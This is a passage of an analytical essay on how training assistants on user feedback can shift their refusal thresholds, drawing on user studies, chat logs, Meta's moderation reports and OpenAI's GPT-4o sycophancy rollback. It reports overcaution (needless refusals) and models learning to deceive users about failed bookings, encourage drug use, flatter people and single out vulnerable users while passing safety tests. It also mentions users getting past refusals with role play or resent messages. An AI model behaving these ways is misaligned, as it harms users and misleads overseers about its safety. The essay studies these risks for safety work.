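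Filters can also make refusal rates differ between topics. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology requests than other models, and attributed this to Anthropic's separate biology classifiers. Feedback that changed only the model would not change the part of the assistant's threshold set by those classifiers.

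Dong and colleagues' results could reconcile the two pictures. A model's criterion on their questions poorly predicted its criterion on other benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.01 on one of them. But when they moved the criterion by training, it moved in the same direction on all the benchmarks. If refusal works similarly, an assistant may have a different threshold for each topic while objections about one topic still raise all of them, which would be the dangerous case from the three-topic calculation.

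Their results also make it less certain which refusals would disappear first. In the two-curve model, a rising threshold lets through borderline requests before clearly harmful ones. But the answers of the models in this experiment depended on whether an action helped and depended little on how much. None said "yes" reliably more often at a score of +3 than at +1. If refusals followed the same pattern, drift would weaken them about equally for mild and grave harms, and the first unit of drift would be more harmful than the running example suggests.

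Tests on refusal give mixed evidence about models' sensitivity to harm. In the study of models predicting their own refusals, the refusal rate was 0.3% for requests rated borderline and 57% for requests rated likely harmful, so the degree of harm clearly mattered. Almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, but this is weak evidence of a very sharp threshold because most requests appeared in only three wordings, so their refusal rates could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent decisions for 75 of the 300 requests, so its threshold is not that sharp.

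A model may also use only some of its evidence when deciding whether to refuse. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the open model OLMo-3 refuses mainly when a request looks harmful on the surface. When the harm lay in the user's intention, the model refused only about 17% of the most serious requests, even though its explicit judgments drew on more of its internal information. Such a model has a lower d' for refusing harmful requests than for judging harm. Better training could improve its refusals without teaching it anything new about harm.

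### Curves of unequal width

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested the assumption that the two curves are equally wide, using 168,000 trials in which three open models answered factual questions. The probability of the model's own answer served as the evidence for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The curves differed in width in every condition. In the two models trained to follow instructions, the narrower curve was about 0.5 to 0.65 times as wide as the other, a larger difference than is typical in human memory tests.

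That experiment did not involve refusals, but its result can be applied to them. Suppose the harmful curve is wider and the ratio is 0.6. Each time the real threshold rises by 1, the computed d' rises by 0.4 and the computed c by only 0.8. A developer would see an apparent improvement in sensitivity, although only the threshold had changed. If the harmless curve were wider, the same drift would look like a loss of sensitivity.

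Cacioli also tested temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Changing the temperature changed c, but it also changed how well the evidence separated right from wrong answers, partly because a model gives different answers at different temperatures. Developers who compare an assistant's threshold over time should therefore keep such settings fixed.

### Monitoring an assistant for drift

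A developer can estimate c by giving the assistant test requests that experts have already labelled harmful or harmless. The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many requests there are of each kind. If n is the number of harmful requests and also the number of harmless ones, the standard error of c, which measures its likely sampling error, is approximately:

standard error of c = ½ √[ H(1 − H)/(n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n × φ(z(F))²) ]

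H and F are the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the given point. When d' is 3 and c is 0, the standard error of c is about 0.10 with 200 requests of each kind and about 0.04 with 1,000.

To detect drift, the developer must compare two estimates, both of which contain error. With a new sample of 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests each time, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.4 for the developer to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant change. In the running example, a rise from 0 to 0.4 increases harmful compliances from 13 to 27. With 1,000 requests of each kind, the developer could detect a rise of about 0.17 equally well, which would increase harmful compliances from 13 to 18.

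Using the same requests in both tests improves the comparison because the effect of which requests happened to be chosen largely cancels out. The developer must keep those requests out of the training data. Otherwise, the assistant could learn to refuse the test requests correctly while its threshold for everything else kept rising.

Counting refusals in ordinary traffic takes less work but is much less informative. The table shows four versions of the assistant in the running example, each receiving 10,000 requests, 200 of them harmful.

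| Version | d' | c | Needless refusals | Harmful compliances | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0 | 655 | 13 | 8.4% |
| Higher threshold | 3.0 | 0.4 | 281 | 27 | 4.5% |
| Better at recognising harmless requests | 3.4 | 0.2 | 281 | 13 | 4.7% |
| Worse at recognising harmful requests | 2.6 | 0.2 | 655 | 27 | 8.3% |

The second and third versions have almost the same refusal rate, but the second complies with twice as many harmful requests as the third. The fourth also complies with twice as many harmful requests as the original, though their refusal rates are almost the same. A change in who uses the assistant could also alter the refusal rate, even if the model stayed the same.

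The value of c is also not enough by itself, because it is 0.2 both for the assistant that became better at recognising harmless requests and for the one that became worse at recognising harmful ones. A developer needs both d' and c, or the two refusal rates from which they are calculated. The advantage of the separate rates is that they don't depend on the shape of the curves.

A single test set can also hide drift in one topic, because a small topic can drift a long way before it affects the overall average. If 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests are spread evenly over ten topics, each topic gets only 20 of each kind. The standard error of each topic's threshold is then about 0.3, and the formula itself becomes unreliable with so few requests. Developers could put most of their test requests into the topics where harmful compliance would be worst.

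## User studies and chat logs: who objects to a refusal

The drift equation depends on three rates, for which the earlier examples used invented values: how often users object to needless refusals (a), how often they object to correct ones (b), and how often someone reports harmful compliance (m). Evidence about these rates comes from user studies and chat logs. In the user studies, researchers show people a refusal and ask them to rate it, which measures how much people dislike refusals but not how many would have complained unprompted. Other researchers search logs of real conversations for what users did after a refusal. This comes closer to measuring an objection rate, but researchers can seldom tell from the logs whether a refusal was right.

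### Ratings and votes

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States to try four simulated chatbots and rate eight responses each, 3,840 in all. Participants were told to imagine a purpose for each question. For example, they might be asking for classic jokes to compile a coffee-table book or to offend a particular group. The chatbot either answered in full or gave one of four lesser responses: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, or "partial compliance", meaning a vague answer without usable details.

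On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction was about 5.5 for full answers and 2.1 for flat refusals. Refusals that gave a reason or offered something else scored only about 2.8. Partial compliance scored 4.1, so it lowered satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But it may have scored well partly because it hid the refusal. The researchers defined it as a response that seems cooperative and never discloses that anything was withheld, and participants couldn't ask a second question to find out.

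Votes on real prompts show a similar dislike of refusals. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, using a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from refusals for lack of ability or information. The classifier matched hand-made labels on 88% of test responses.

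| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals lost about six times as often as they won. They won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer from the other model, while technical refusals won 13%. Answers with an ethical warning did as well as ordinary ones, so voters seem to mind not getting an answer more than they mind a moral remark.

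Refusals can still matter little to people choosing a model. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, which also uses votes from this website, finds that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones but still hold larger market shares because their answers are better. A developer's model could therefore refuse too often or too rarely without a visible effect on its market share.

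### Does a bad purpose make people accept a refusal?

If people with bad intentions accepted refusals without complaint, b would be low, and objections to correct refusals would raise the threshold much less.

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the imagined purpose explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction. The table shows the predicted satisfaction for each combination of response and purpose, relative to a full answer to someone with a benign purpose. Each prediction is the sum of the relevant terms in their regression.

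| Response | Benign purpose | Malicious purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Offer of related information | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Flat refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 |

People imagining a malicious purpose strongly disliked a flat refusal, though slightly less than people imagining a benign one. The paper describes refused malicious users as reacting more negatively. Some of the regression's terms support that description when read individually, but adding up all the terms for an outright refusal gives the opposite result.

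On its face, this suggests that b is nearly as high as a, which the worst cases in the theory assume. However, the participants were acting, and the researchers could not check whether they stayed in role. A real fraudster may expect a refusal and not mind it, or may be angrier than any volunteer.

A bigger problem is that the questions all looked innocent. One was "How do vaccines work?", which the malicious version paired with a plan to spread falsehoods about vaccines. An assistant that sees only the question should answer it, so refusing is needless whatever the sender intends. The participants seem to have agreed, since even those told to imagine a malicious purpose rated a full answer as more ethically appropriate than a flat refusal, by about 1.7 points out of seven. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike being refused an ordinary question even when they imagine a bad reason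 for asking it. It is much weaker evidence of how people react when an assistant refuses to write a phishing email.

The Arena votes cover a wider range of prompts, including some plainly about illegal acts. Pasch found that voters judged ethical refusals less harshly when a moderation filter marked the prompt as sensitive. This is a reason to expect b to be lower than a, as in the earlier example where needlessly refused users objected four times as often. But sensitive prompts are not always harmful, and voting against a refusal takes a single click on a site that exists to collect votes.

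### When explanations help

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals based on inability rather than harm, so their results apply to safety refusals only by analogy. Their 599 participants each read 18 answers to general-knowledge questions about subjects such as health and law. Some answers were correct, some were hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible), and in four of the five groups a few were refusals such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

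Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then hallucinations, then refusals. They weren't simply fooled, since they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. This matters for the drift argument because what people like can differ from what they judge to be good, even when the same person gives both ratings a few seconds apart. A training process that uses only the satisfaction ratings loses the accuracy judgments.

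Explanations helped when refusals were infrequent. In the groups that saw two refusals among the 18 responses, adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. In the groups that saw four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants still liked explained refusals far less than false answers.

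If safety refusals work the same way, the objection rate for an assistant that explains its refusals would fall as its threshold rose and refusals became rarer. The upward push on the threshold would then fade faster than the drift equation predicts, and the balance point would be lower. The experiment compared only two frequencies in one short session, so it cannot show how large this effect would be over months of use.

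Feedback on refusals also depends on whether users rate each answer or the whole system. Participants rated the whole system at the end of the session, and those who had seen refusals rated it about as highly as those who had seen none. Only people with a strong need for definite answers rated refusing systems lower, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. A developer who asked users to rate the assistant once a week might therefore learn little about refusals, while one who collected a rating for each answer would get a clear signal against them.

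### Human voters and model judges

Developers often use a language model in place of human raters because it is cheaper. Pasch's *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025) found that model judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. Replacing users' votes with a model's judgments would therefore weaken the upward pressure on the refusal threshold.

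Replacing users with a model judge would not necessarily put the threshold in the right place. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and five reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. Several ranked flat refusals first when the purpose was malicious, and partial compliance often ranked last among the lesser responses. But on requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models preferred a full answer whatever the purpose. The switch would therefore replace the users' bias with another, whose direction depends on the judge.

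### What refused users do next

All the evidence so far comes from asking people for their opinions. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead looked at what users did after refusals in two datasets of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Simply comparing refused users with the rest would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. To estimate the effect of the refusal itself, Kireyev compared what users did after refusals and answers to nearly identical prompts. This is possible because models' replies are partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. One request for a cartoon plot appeared word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused nine times and answered once. For another model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but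 the adjustment reduced that gap to 3 points.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model and chat log with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. For one version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in one sample of WildChat traffic and 2.9 in another, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

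A language model then sorted the messages that users sent after a refusal. The table shows the results as shares of all 22,242 refused conversations in those 13 samples.

| What the user did after a refusal | Share of refused conversations |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 86.3% |
| Repeated or reworded the request | 6.9% |
| Tried to get around the refusal, for example with role play or threats | 2.3% |
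| Sent an empty message | 1.8% |
| Changed the subject | 1.2% |
| Complained without trying again | 1.0% |
| Said thanks, closed the conversation or made small talk | 0.3% |
| Did something else | 0.2% |

By these figures, users explicitly complain about roughly 1% of refusals, even though people in experiments express strong dislike of them. The objection rate rises to about 10%, half of the 20% in the running example, if repeated requests and attempts to get around the refusal also count.

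The difference between 1% and 10% changes where the threshold settles. Suppose users object to correct and needless refusals equally often, and someone reports 1% of harmful compliances. If training counts only complaints, the threshold in the running example settles at about 1.6, and the assistant answers just over half of the harmful requests. If training also counts repeated requests, the threshold settles at about 2.8, and the assistant answers 91% of them. A developer who searches chats more thoroughly for signs of dissatisfaction, without searching as hard for signs of harm, makes the problem worse.

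In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty, so they were not objections in the ordinary sense. An empty message makes the model respond again, and these users had found that refusals were partly a matter of chance. In a spot check, the new response often contained what the model had just refused to write.

The logs are a limited source for a and b. Kireyev included only prompts with some sign of risk and did not judge which refusals were right, so the 10% includes objections to both needless and correct refusals. The people who tried to trick the model probably deserved a refusal more often than the rest, but users with innocent requests learn those tricks too. Both sets of logs include many enthusiasts and testers, who may be more persistent than the public. The models in the logs date from 2023 to 2025.

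### Most negative feedback is about answers

A user who writes "could you label the y-axis?" under a chart is also giving feedback, because the request implies the chart was not good enough. Liu and colleagues looked for this implicit feedback in the same two collections of conversations. They divided negative feedback into four types: rewording the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out.

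By this broad definition, feedback is very common among users who keep talking. The researchers annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS conversations also contained a great deal of feedback, but other researchers had already selected them because they contained it, so they aren't evidence of how common it is.

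Refusals made up about 2.5% of the responses that Liu and colleagues sampled from LMSYS and under 1% of those from WildChat. They were no more common among responses that drew negative feedback than among random ones. The researchers concluded that users mostly react to unsatisfactory answers. The data are the best evidence against the idea that dissatisfied users are mainly users who were refused. If refusals drew objections far more often than answers did, they should have been more common among the responses that drew negative feedback.

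This comparison is limited. Only 25 of the 1,000 responses (2.5%) were refusals, too few to reliably show a difference even if refusals were 50% more likely to draw negative feedback. The comparison also counts only written feedback, so it misses the most common reaction to a refusal, which is to stop writing. Because almost any follow-up question counts as negative feedback, the rate for ordinary answers is already very high, which leaves little room for refusals to exceed it. In Kireyev's data, however, explicit complaints made up 8.1% of the non-empty messages after a refusal and 1.0% of those after an answer.

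Complaints about charts and essays, however numerous, don't enter the drift equation as long as training uses them only to improve answers. But they do make complaints about refusals harder for developers to find. A team that reads a random sample of 100 complaints may find one or two about refusals, far too few to judge whether those refusals were right.

Extracting this feedback automatically adds errors. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in whole conversations. It found 36% of the messages that human annotators had labeled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Two human annotators also disagreed fairly often about the type of feedback. Their agreement score was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

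Missing real objections may do less damage than detecting false ones. If a detector overlooks two thirds of the objections in chats, a and b both fall by two thirds. Reports of harm from victims or the press reach the company by another route, so m stays the same and the balance point falls. But if the detector also mistakes a change of subject after a refusal for an objection, a and b rise again.

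### Three kinds of missing feedback

Thanks for correct refusals could offset some of the objections, but users seldom offer any. Only 0.3% of the refused conversations in Kireyev's data continued with thanks, a goodbye or small talk, and that figure includes needless refusals. The Arena votes show a little more approval, with 4% of ethical refusals beating an ordinary answer, but the site asked those voters for their opinion. Neither source separates correct refusals from needless ones, so the rate of thanks for correct refusals is unknown here, though it is unlikely to be high.

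Some evidence suggests that harmful compliances please the people who request them. In the role-playing experiment, a full answer satisfied people with a malicious purpose almost as much as people with a benign one. In the logs, Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. Some of that praise came from users who were trying to break a model's rules and praised it to get more out of it. A training process that rewarded praised answers would reward giving in to this tactic. But Liu and colleagues did not count how many harmful compliances drew praise, and that number can't be inferred from a small difference in average toxicity.

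**Refused users who leave in silence.** This gap is the best measured, thanks to Kireyev's comparison of refused and answered prompts. Many of the 86% who sent nothing more would have left anyway. In one large sample, only about two in five users wrote again after getting an answer. Refusals caused the 3 to 17 points, at least in the samples with a clear effect. Those points measure departures from a single conversation, and a user who leaves one chat may soon open another.

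How a developer interprets this silence can matter more than how many users complain. The earlier calculation treated silence as approval, so it counted users who said nothing after a refusal slightly in favour of refusing, but the logs suggest that some of them were dissatisfied. A developer might respond by training the assistant to keep people talking, which would count everyone who leaves as objecting, including people the assistant was right to refuse. This would push the assistant to refuse less even if nobody pressed a thumbs-down button. Kireyev warns against using the method this way because the downsides of refusing have to be weighed against the harm that refusals prevent.

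None of these sources gives a value for m, because none tracks the people hurt by harmful compliance. If users object to 1% to 10% of refusals, the threshold in the running example could settle almost anywhere, depending on whether someone reports one in ten harmful compliances or one in ten thousand.

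## Training on user feedback: experiments and deployed systems

Objections can move a refusal threshold only if developers train on them and the model learns from them roughly as the drift equation assumes. Meta has trained on the hearts that people give its chatbot's replies, and OpenAI has trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Experiments with this kind of data come closest to testing the whole argument, though each leaves out part of it.

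### Training on approval

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models on reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot and measured both harmful compliance and needless refusal. Users can give a reply a heart, but only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts. They counted every reply without a heart as a failure.

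The lack of a heart therefore counted against a reply, whatever the assistant had done. People seldom give a heart to a reply that turns them down, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The researchers used a safety classifier to try to remove such cases from the training data, but this barely helped, possibly because needless refusals rarely earn hearts either, and the reward model still learned from the remaining data that refusals are unpopular.

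The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also learned from a helpfulness score with a weight of 0.7 and a safety score with a weight of 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgments. The table adds estimates of d' and c, calculated by counting every unsafe response as a failure to refuse.

| Weight on hearts | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | d' | c | Change in hearts from real users |
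|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 2.25 | −0.08 | – |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.23 | −0.02 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.19 | −0.04 | +28% |

The threshold rose in both versions that learned from hearts, as the drift argument predicts, but by no more than 0.06. In the running example, a rise of 0.06 would prevent about 73 needless refusals and add two harmful compliances. Tripling the weight on hearts did not increase the shift. Even with 1,000 test prompts of each kind, chance could easily produce a difference this small, so the result only weakly supports upward drift.

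The effect might be small for three reasons. First, hearts mostly reward a warm tone, and the most visible change was more cheerful models. The version with the highest weight on hearts also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. Second, the safety score supplied the downward push that is missing when a developer trains only on user feedback. Third, the researchers penalised each model for moving too far from its starting point, which would act like the leak in the theory.

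It is also unclear whether users' preferences caused the shift. As the weight on hearts rose from 0 to 0.3, the safety score's share of the total weight fell from 30% to 23%, and safety may have declined just because of that. The researchers used predicted hearts only on prompts from real traffic and scored a separate set of adversarial prompts for safety. If hearts did weaken refusals of harmful prompts, most of that effect must have carried over from training on ordinary requests.

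Developers can also use such a reward model to choose which version to release. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, along with separate checks for safety and accuracy. Without those checks, choosing releases by this score would be the same hill climbing described earlier, but on hearts instead of complaints.

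### Training on dissatisfaction

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on user dissatisfaction instead of approval. The name stands for Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training and is unrelated to threshold drift. They report that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, so they looked for dissatisfaction in users' follow-up messages.

WildFeedback is a dataset built from the WildChat conversations. To label it, GPT-4 used conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to derive criteria for telling satisfied users from dissatisfied ones, then applied those criteria to the rest. Of 88,920 conversations, 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction.

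The method trains the model on pairs of replies, one rejected and one chosen. The user disliked the rejected reply, and the model itself wrote the chosen one after seeing the user's complaint and an instruction to do better. Nobody checks whether the complaint was fair. Training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the updated model writes the chosen replies for the next round.

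The method improved the models' answers. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's score on WildBench, a test made from difficult real requests, rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38% to 47%. A rival method that used replies from satisfied users as its good examples lowered the WildBench score to 37.9. Complaints therefore contain useful information about quality, which gives developers a good reason to train on them.

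If a user complained about a correct refusal, that refusal would become the rejected reply and the model's response to the complaint would become the chosen one. Training on this pair would teach the model to answer if it had given in to the complaint, but would teach it little about whether to refuse if it had refused again. The method should therefore mainly weaken refusals that the model would already abandon when a user complained.

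Probably few of the pairs involved refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up under 1% of the WildChat responses they sampled. If the same was true here, about 100 of the roughly 11,000 dissatisfied examples contained one.

Wang and colleagues tested for harmful compliance using AdvBench, a list of openly harmful instructions. They report an attack success rate of 0.01 before training, 0.02 after one round and 0.01 after two. They label these figures as percentages, but the figures are probably proportions, because even one success among AdvBench's 520 prompts would be 0.19%.

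This test is poorly suited to detecting drift. If a model refuses 99% of such prompts, a threshold rise of 0.1 would increase harmful compliance only from 1% to about 1.3%. The researchers report no test of needless refusals, so we cannot estimate c. Their results are good evidence that a model trained on complaints can still refuse blatantly harmful requests, but almost no evidence about borderline requests, where the effects of a rising threshold should show up first.

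### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users approve of harmful answers. Language models played the users and rated an assistant's replies from the users' point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations got a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. The assistant, a safety-trained Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, then trained on these labels over several rounds.

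In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and gave high ratings for encouragement. In another, users asked for help booking a ticket. The booking tool always failed, and these users disliked hearing about errors. Other users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, or asked political questions that revealed their own views.

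The assistant behaved well in nearly all of these conversations before training. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging people to use heroin and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar behaviour.

The therapist setting is the closest to harmful compliance because the assistant began to support, and even advise on, things it had previously discouraged. The result shows that ratings can overcome safety training when users directly reward harm. The experiment does not measure how many real users would do this, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for every user to reward such encouragement.

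Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapist experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave it to them, while still treating the other 98% properly. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, they suggest that the number of conversations in which users reward harmful encouragement matters more than their share of the total. If so, the rarity of harmful requests would do little to protect a popular assistant, because even a tiny share of its traffic could supply thousands of examples.

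The assistant had in effect learned a higher threshold for the users most likely to approve of harmful help, whereas in the drift equation one threshold rises for everyone. A developer who estimated c from test requests without information about the user might find no change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity missed the problem, because the assistant scored the same as before training.

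Adding general safety data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training mix. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which made the assistant look safer than it was.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings but not reliably. By the end of one therapist experiment, GPT-4o-mini was rejecting almost every conversation, but the assistant had learned to be harmful anyway. It seems to have learned from the milder conversations that remained, in which slightly worse advice got higher ratings, and then gone further in the same direction. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

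These failures contrast with Meta's experiment, in which unsafe responses rose by only 1.4 percentage points. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is what the ratings rewarded. The hearts in Meta's experiment mostly rewarded friendliness, while the simulated users rewarded harmful behavior directly. General safety data may do little to counteract such feedback when it doesn't cover the situations in which users reward harm.

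### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. Training on users' ratings contributed to the failure. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

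OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The safety reward may have lost influence in the same way in Meta's experiment, where adding a reward for hearts reduced safety's share of the total weight.

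The failure concerned agreement with users rather than refusal. Users' thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The episode is therefore good evidence that a large developer trained a deployed assistant on users' ratings, but only indirect evidence of how those ratings affect a refusal threshold.

OpenAI's decision to release the update resembles the earlier example of a developer watching a dashboard. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

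OpenAI also wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This assumption is reasonable for most replies but riskier for refusals, because users also object to correct refusals.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but it might have caught a large rise in the refusal threshold before release because its models already had to pass safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users. A smaller rise that passed those tests could have lasted much longer than the flattery did, because someone who gets help with a fraud has no reason to report it, while anyone who talked to the flattering model could notice the problem.

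### Tracking refusals from outside

Outsiders can look for changes in a deployed model by sending it the same requests repeatedly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models about every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of these requests. GPT-5, which OpenAI released during the study, refused 1.2%.

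Much of this large apparent drop in needless refusals may be unrelated to the pages' subject matter. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. However, the stated reason is not always believable. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page about the persecution of Uyghurs because of its length and complexity, but over the repeated rounds of checks it complied more than 380 times with requests to repeat longer pages. The difference in refusals over content could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 2.7 percentage points.

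The researchers also left out replies that seemed to comply but changed or omitted part of the text. They say newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly do this, so some of the apparent drop may come from a change in how the models refuse.

Refusals on single topics sometimes rose suddenly. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the rise was roughly four more refusals. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, citing dangerous medical details. OpenAI had not announced a policy change. Dai and colleagues note that a Texas bill on abortion medication was in the news at the time, but they could only speculate about a connection.

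Chance also affects these records. When the researchers sent some requests to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each, it always refused to repeat "History of abortion" and never refused a page about skilled workers. It refused a page about anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. A request near the threshold can therefore get different replies even if the model hasn't changed, and a single check every two weeks can miss that variation.

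Wikipedia pages are almost always harmless to repeat, so this method measures only needless refusals. If GPT-5's lower rate reflects a real change, its threshold may have risen by about 0.5 with no change in sensitivity, which would also make it comply with more harmful requests. The test cannot distinguish this from the model becoming better at recognising harmless text while refusing just as many harmful requests.

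### Meta's count of both errors

Meta publishes figures on two kinds of error in its moderation of Facebook and Instagram. It can remove an acceptable post, which is like a needless refusal, or leave up a post that breaks the rules, which is like harmful compliance. Removing a post that breaks the rules is like a correct refusal.

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. In January 2025 it announced changes to reduce these mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other systems more information to improve their accuracy, and required more confidence before removing a post. In signal detection terms, the extra information should raise sensitivity, while requiring more confidence raises the threshold.

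By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistaken removals in the United States. Over the same period, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the reduction in mistakes had passed 75%. Violent content had increased again, which Meta attributed to its changes to reduce mistakes.

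Meta's figures show the trade-off that signal detection theory predicts, in a system that handles billions of posts. Meta raised its thresholds deliberately, so the figures are not evidence of drift.

If Meta had relied only on complaints, it would have had a misleadingly good picture. In the first quarter of 2025, it removed fewer posts and restored fewer on appeal. Meta found the rise in violent content by checking samples of what people see on its platforms, whether or not anyone has complained.

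Meta partly reversed course after the increase in the second quarter, improving its guidance on enforcement and taking other measures to limit violent content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), an adjustment to its automated detection in late 2025 cut violent content's share of views on Facebook from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. Evidence of harm led Meta to tighten enforcement, though that evidence came from its own measurements and not from victims. Harm is also easier to discover on a social network than in a private chat, where often only the user sees the reply.

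Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the worldwide share of removals that were correct at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). A higher share does not necessarily mean that Meta has become better at recognising violations, because raising the threshold for removal also increases that share.

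### Why these records cannot isolate drift

Counting both errors is still not enough to explain why they changed. The table tracks violent and graphic content on Facebook across Meta's reports.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
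| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

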